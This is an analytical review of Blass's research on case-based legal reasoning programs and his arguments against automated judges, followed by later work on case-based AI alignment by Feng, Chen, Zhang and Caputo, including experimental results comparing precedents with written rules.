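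The results also complicate the earlier finding that generalizations make better precedents than single cases. Direct analogy solved 17 claims on its first strict answer, and 11 of those solutions came from a match with a single case that had never merged with another. In the 2015 experiment, each dilemma had three others with the same moral structure, but many tort cases had no close match. Blass made the task easier by choosing cases that resembled at least one other and by presenting similar cases together. Presenting the cases in random order did not make the analogy methods significantly worse, but he did not test the rules that way.

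Both language models in the table are far weaker than those of 2026, so beating them doesn't show much about how Blass's methods compare with current models. Even at the time, legalBERT scored only somewhat above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Blass and Forbus suggested trying ChatGPT on the dataset. Their more durable argument for the learned rules is that a person can inspect them. For example, a lawyer who read a trespass rule with no condition about permission would see at once that it was wrong.

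### Novel cases and common sense

In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) had already given a reason to doubt that such programs could handle unfamiliar situations. They point out that most legal software compares cases as lists of legally relevant features, which a person has usually identified beforehand. In hard cases, lawyers use analogy earlier, to decide whether a feature is present.

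One of their examples is *Dillon v. Legg*, in which a California court let a mother sue a driver for the distress of seeing her child killed. The court made the closeness of the relationship one of the relevant factors. Suppose the witness had been the child's kindergarten teacher. Arguments about how close she was to the child would draw on knowledge from outside the law. Someone could argue that teachers, like mothers, love the children they care for, and someone else could reply that teachers have many children in their care and look after them less intimately. A nurse who had raised the child, like Juliet's nurse in Shakespeare, would have a stronger claim than the teacher.

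In *California v. Carney*, police searched a motor home in a San Diego parking lot without a warrant and found marijuana. They could search a car without a warrant, but not a house. The Supreme Court majority treated the motor home as a vehicle because its owner was using it as one. A dissenting judge compared it to a dwelling.

A program would need broad knowledge of the everyday world to find and assess such analogies, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon considered it infeasible to write that knowledge down. They cite Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to record common sense by hand. After 13 years it had almost a million statements, yet a team applying it to a US defense project had to add about 80,000 more for the first year's problem alone. Their deeper objection is that the judges in *Carney* disagreed about how to classify a motor home, and no store of knowledge could contain the correct classification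 before the court had chosen it.

Blass's 200 rules are a partial answer to the practical objection, because they show that adding a modest amount of hand-written common sense to a knowledge base derived from Cyc can make real cases usable. But he wrote the rules for situations that recurred in these 88 cases, much as he wrote the units for his 2016 test of common sense with its questions in mind. They would not help with the first case involving a motor home. Blass largely accepts the point, since he argues that a program without such knowledge will learn the wrong legal concepts or none.

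Language models have since weakened the practical objection, because they learn much everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it out as rules. The deeper objection still applies, since a model may produce every argument about the motor home and still have no precedent that settles which one should win.

### How the tests compare with the 2018 plan

Blass used cases from a single state, so the tests don't show whether his method can detect the subtle differences between jurisdictions that he had planned to study. He also didn't check the learned rules against the next decisions in a series. The training cases included some decided after the held-out case, so a program could learn from decisions that the judge in that case could not have read. Blass lists a test restricted to earlier cases as future work. People had to do much of the translation, as he had predicted.

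He carried out his proposed experiment on converting generalizations into rules, but not the one on redescribing facts so that more cases match. The results suggest that redescribing facts would have helped. Many of CASI's incomplete generalizations lacked only the fact that a certain person had performed the act, because the language software had recorded this relation as "doneBy" in one case and "performedBy" in another, and the program did not treat them as the same. The thesis does not list a separate attention mechanism among its contributions, though CASI partly serves that purpose by rejecting comparisons that fail to explain the outcome. The planned study of what computer models of law can and cannot do became a discussion of their limits and an argument against automating legal decisions.

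Blass also added a pilot experiment in which the program generated arguments for both sides. It produced arguments in 58 of the 100 claims. When no rule applied, it searched for the fewest extra facts that would make the plaintiff win, which could help a lawyer decide what evidence to look for. In one case a boss had hit and injured an employee's arm, and the program suggested arguing that the blow had injured the employee. This was true, but the translated facts didn't connect damage to an arm with damage to its owner. When a rule did apply, the program generated a defense by denying the rule or one of the facts at random. Sometimes the defense was that a piece of land was not real estate. Blass calls such arguments laughable and says the pilot lacked the rigor needed for publication.

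More than 100 Illinois contract cases had been simplified but not yet translated when Blass finished his thesis. The thesis reports no experiment in which users taught a system their own ethics, so the customization half of the 2018 proposal remained untested.

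## Blass's objections to AI judges and the later use of cases in alignment

By the time he finished his thesis, Blass had built programs that decided some tort claims correctly, but he had come to believe that no program should ever decide real ones. He first made part of this argument to legal scholars in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* (Blass, 2022). The paper challenged an assumption he found in much writing on law and computers, that a program reaching the same decisions as a judge for the same reasons could replace the judge without changing the rest of the legal system. The law professor Eugene Volokh, for example, had argued that an AI should be able to serve as a judge if it could write persuasive opinions that nobody could tell from a judge's.

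### Whether an automated court would work the same

Computer scientists call two systems behaviorally equivalent if an observer cannot tell them apart. For example, one program might add 47 and 85 in columns, as children learn to, in three operations. Another might repeatedly add 1 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second until the second reaches zero, which takes 85 operations. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell the programs apart, but a programmer investigating why her computer is slow can.

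Blass applies this to a judge who signs her clerk's draft opinion without reading it and plays solitaire instead. If the draft is good and she keeps quiet, the case goes on as if she had studied it. People would still be upset to find out, so they evidently care about something that can't be seen in the decision or its reasons.

Within the legal system, a difference between an AI judge and a human one matters only if someone could appeal because of it. Scholars who ask whether a program gives the right rulings and reasons are in effect taking this view. But litigants, journalists, legislators and interest groups also watch the courts, for different things. Blass argues that together they observe the whole process, and that no replacement is equivalent to the original for an observer who sees everything. They care about how a court treats people as well as who wins. In his thesis, Blass cites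 research that people can accept a loss after a fair hearing more readily than a win handed out arbitrarily.

Earlier reforms show that changing one part of the legal system can affect another. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 to make judges' sentences more uniform, and afterward most defendants took plea deals instead of facing trial and the new guidelines. When states limited payments for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, lawyers found new ways to calculate economic losses, and awards for those losses rose sharply. An automated judge could cause similar trouble just by being easier to understand. If litigants learned that it always accepted a certain expert witness's testimony, they would all try to hire that witness.

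The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to AI. By the same standard, a court changes when its judges start having clerks draft their opinions. Blass accepts this and says reformers should make good changes once they have considered the effects on everyone who uses or watches the courts. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that a program could copy a judge's rulings perfectly and that a government could lawfully authorize it. Blass therefore argues for caution and leaves open whether a society that understood the consequences should want AI judges.

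### The argument from arbitrary values

In his thesis, Blass says that it should not. His main argument concerns cases in which a judge has to make new law:

1. Sometimes statutes and precedents don't settle a dispute, so the judge must craft a rule.
2. Her reasons for choosing one rule over another eventually rest on a value that some reasonable people reject, such as putting individual autonomy before collective need.
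3. An AI's reasons would rest on values that people had put into it, or on values it had derived from those.
4. Other people could have put in different values that were equally legitimate. The AI's values are therefore arbitrary, and so is any rule based on them.
5. A judge's values have survived a lifetime of experience, and she feels them as convictions. People who disagree with her can still accept that she did what she believed was right.
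6. A human should therefore make the rule.

Blass thinks such cases are fairly rare, and he allows that an AI might one day deal justly with straightforward ones. He says a conscious AI whose convictions came from living in the world could qualify as a judge, but no such AI existed when he wrote.

One objection is that a judge's values are accidental too, since she would have had different ones if she had grown up elsewhere. Blass answers that her value is not arbitrary so long as it is not arbitrary to her, but this changes what "arbitrary" means. In step 4, a value is arbitrary because it could have been different, which is as true of the judge's values as of the machine's. In step 5, a value is not arbitrary if someone holds it with conviction, so a fanatic's values would not be arbitrary either. The fact that a judge's values have lasted a lifetime also doesn't prove much if she never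 met anyone they would harm.

Blass's remaining objection is that people will accept a contested ruling as legitimate from a person who was trying to do right, but not from a machine. This is partly an empirical question, and the research he cites is mixed. One study found that people see automated legal judgments as less fair than human ones, while a large literature on "automation bias" finds that people tend to regard machines as more objective and trustworthy. He concedes that a majority might one day want AI judges, and that he would then have to accept their decisions as legitimate.

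Another reply is that an elected legislature could choose the AI's values. Blass agrees that this would not necessarily be undemocratic, but he objects that the AI's rules could just as easily have come out the other way, and that a value people can change "on a dime" is hardly a value. This is his weakest answer, because legislatures can also rewrite statutes, and few people think a speed limit is illegitimate because parliament could have picked another number. A better answer would be that legislators cannot foresee what a broad value will imply in a dispute nobody has imagined. That is a reason to keep a person in charge of new rules, but it does not bear on whether the value is arbitrary.

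Blass also considers giving the AI only values that most people share. Sunstein's work on shallow agreements suggests that people who disagree about why labor unions matter may still agree to protect them. Blass replies that many people disapprove of unions, and that an AI that supported them without knowing why would be even more suspect. He concedes that an AI that applied fixed principles consistently might be preferable if the only alternative were partisan judges constrained only by their own beliefs. But he thinks this is a false choice, because he assumes that judges generally try to follow the law.

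Blass makes a similar argument about vague legal terms such as "reasonable", also based on how decisions look to the people they affect. A program might set out every argument about whether a driver took reasonable care and prove that the question could go either way. Its final answer would then look like a coin toss, and higher courts have overturned decisions after learning that a judge or jury tossed a coin. A human's answer would be no easier to prove, but Blass expects people to see it as based on experience.

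His practical objections don't depend on any of this, and they are more convincing. Governments usually buy software from private companies, which can keep its workings secret. A government could avoid this by building and owning its system, but Blass doubts that one would, given how governments have bought such systems so far. Historical legal data also contain injustices, which a program trained on them can repeat while appearing objective. And a flaw in a program may affect every case it decides, whereas a human judge makes mistakes one case at a time.

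Blass reports in a footnote that he had not always held these views. Someone had recently reminded him that, when he started graduate school, he had argued "vehemently" that automated systems could make better judges than humans. He believed the person, but found it hard to imagine having felt that way.

### Helping people who cannot afford a lawyer

Blass wanted his program to inform people rather than decide cases. It was meant to help them understand what the law is, how it might apply to their situation, and which facts would have to be different for them to win. The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to criminal defendants but not to people in civil disputes. A study of state courts in 2012 and 2013 found that 96 percent of plaintiffs in civil cases had a lawyer, but only 46 percent of defendants did. Many other people never reach a court. Blass extrapolates from figures published by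 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal help for the poor, to estimate that low-income Americans go without help for more than four million legal problems a year because they expect it to cost too much.

Blass thinks such a system should be free, or cost no more than it takes to run. A company that charged for it would gain from every extra lawsuit at almost no cost to itself, so it would have a reason to encourage people to sue. He also thinks the system could backfire, because law firms might use it to screen out clients they would otherwise have represented.

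This goal is more modest than that of the 2018 paper, where Blass wanted AI systems in general to behave legally and ethically. A legal adviser needs to know the law, but it doesn't need its own view of what the law should be.

### Whether the argument undercuts customization

The 2018 proposal called for AI with the kind of values that Blass later distrusted, ones that a user supplies through examples and can presumably replace by supplying others. Easily changed values are a defect in a judge, because litigants cannot opt out of the ruling and need some assurance that it wasn't made up for the occasion. But a user may want them in a personal assistant, which should stop telling white lies if she stops believing they are harmless.

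The user also has the conviction that Blass looks for in a judge. His later argument gives customization some support. If the values a company builds into a product are arbitrary from the user's point of view, that is a reason to let her replace them with her own.

Customization is harder to defend when the system makes decisions about other people than when it handles the user's own affairs. Suppose a landlord uses a few examples to teach an assistant which rental applicants to reject, within the limits of housing law. The applicants cannot change its values and have to live with the result, much like litigants before a judge. The landlord could say that he would have applied the same values if he had read the applications himself. But if he never looks at the rejections, he is like the judge playing solitaire. The thesis's reasoning implies that he should at least review them.

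### Building a stock of cases for language models

Blass's programs needed cases written in formal logic, which took a lot of work to prepare. Language models can read cases in ordinary English, and in 2023 a group at the University of Washington began using cases to guide them. At the time, developers mostly shaped a model's behavior by training it on people's ratings of its answers. In Constitutional AI, a variant developed by the company Anthropic, a second model rates the answers using a written list of principles.

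In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed supplementing such principles with a collection of judged cases, an approach now often called case-based alignment. Each case pairs a question someone might ask an AI with people's judgments about which kinds of answer would be appropriate. OpenAI funded the work through a program on democratic input to AI.

The researchers started with 33 legal questions, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what its legal strategy should be. In six online workshops, twenty legal experts discussed five possible types of response: a warning about content policy, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They also named the features of each case that affected their choice. For the game company, these included where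 it operated, whether any users were minors, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

The language model GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one feature at a time. In one version of the game question the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public would rate each type of response for appropriateness and possible harm, and edit any variations that made no sense.

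These variations serve as the near-misses that Blass hoped in 2016 to find among the public's stories, but a language model can write them on demand. If people's judgments change when only the users' ages change, age matters. The method still cannot test a feature that none of the experts mentioned. Feng and colleagues describe a process with examples from one field, and they did not test whether a model with access to the finished collection gives better answers.

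### Precedents compared with written rules

Two members of the group did run such a comparison, on simpler decisions. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, had people and a language model decide new cases by consulting old ones, in three steps:

1. A program converts each case's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
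2. A person or a language model marks each of these as a precedent or as not applicable, without having to explain why.
3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision, with a fixed procedure for breaking ties.

They tested this on two tasks. One was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as one of two groups would rate them. Both groups had often seen toxic posts, but only one had been targeted by them. The researchers recruited 35 people from Reddit and 60 from a survey platform, and used a version of GPT-4 as the language model. For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from written rules. These were each community's published guidelines for the first task and a list adapted from the original toxicity rating instructions for the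 second.

| Whose decisions to match | Gain for people using cases (percentage points) | Gain for the language model using cases (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games moderators | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

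The gains are large, but the comparison favored cases. The past cases came from the same records as the correct answers, so they contained direct evidence of how these moderators and raters behaved. The written rules lacked this evidence, and they were the same for both groups of toxicity raters, even though the researchers had chosen the groups because their ratings differed. The experiment is good evidence that past decisions convey a group's actual practice better than its published guidelines do, but it doesn't show whether they would beat rules carefully written to describe that practice. The test with people was also small, and the r/Coronavirus result rests on a single batch of ten comments. As with MoralDM, a high score means only that the method matched people's own decisions, whether or not those decisions were fair.

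Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own final decision after reviewing the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made from written rules. People in those groups benefited from precedents only when the ones they had picked determined the outcome. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people discuss who was at fault in personal conflicts, free decisions beat rule-based ones by 20 points, while binding precedents made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that this community's moderators are lenient in doubtful cases, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

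The method is less like Blass's programs than its name suggests, because it never merges cases or extracts a rule. Nobody can therefore inspect a rule for mistakes, but a person can see which precedents led to a decision. The method suits the communities that the 2018 paper left out, because a community can supply its own past decisions, and members who disagree with a ruling can argue about whether the precedent applies.

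### Cases and constitutions

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this approach with written AI constitutions. He argues that lawmakers and AI developers face the same problem of guiding powerful decision-makers in situations nobody has foreseen. They can use general principles or examples, and each method has a characteristic weakness.

The weakness of principles is that they are vague. Anthropic's researchers once trained a model on little more than the idea that it should do what is good for humanity. It detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings. But the researchers hadn't defined "good for humanity", so the meaning came from the model's training text, which reflects some cultures and periods more than others. This complicates Blass's claim that people put an AI's values into it. A company may choose the word "fair" while the training text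 supplies most of its meaning, so nobody really chose the value that the model applies.

Examples can make a principle's meaning more definite, since the people who choose the principle can also show what they think it requires. Their weakness, familiar from legal analogy, is that they don't establish which similarities matter. Caputo criticizes the Washington group, with which he has since begun to collaborate, for having experts select the relevant features, which leaves out the views of non-experts.

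Caputo proposes combining cases and rules. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate borderline cases for each, and people would decide those cases and give reasons. When people who had chosen different principles reached the same verdict, the model would treat that verdict as settled and reason from it. Higher-ranking principles would settle conflicts and protect minorities. Caputo says only experiments can show whether any of this works. The proposal at least gives cases and rules separate roles, whereas Blass's 2018 paper relied on cases alone for ethics.

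Caputo also discusses who decides which principles AI follows. AI companies have written the policies for their own models, and Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Companies have trained models to refuse requests for hate speech and for help with crimes. Much hate speech is legal in the United States, so these limits are stricter than Blass's. They rule out some lawful cruelty, but only by letting the company's ethics override the user's. Having the public write the principles would not fully solve this problem, because the majority's choices would still govern people who rejected them. In a note, Caputo raises the possibility of letting people set the values of the AI they use in daily life, since their conversations with it are largely private. This is close to what Blass meant by customization.

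Blass and Caputo differ more on judges. Caputo suggests that a model could check whether a judge's ruling follows plausibly from precedent, and he calls having the model decide cases itself the "obvious final stage". He adds only that there may be "representational or humanistic reasons" to keep human judges. Blass tried to spell out those reasons.

### Reception of the 2018 paper

None of these three works on case-based alignment cites Blass's 2018 paper or the 2015 experiment. Feng and colleagues trace their approach to older research on case-based reasoning in AI, to moral philosophy and to Sunstein. Chen and Zhang cite Kevin Ashley's 1991 book on modeling legal argument with cases, and Caputo relies mainly on legal theorists. Blass used some of the same literature, including Ashley and Sunstein, so the resemblance between his proposal and theirs is not evidence that he influenced them.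 Blass himself continued the MoralDM work in his thesis, which cites the 2015 experiment as part of that work.
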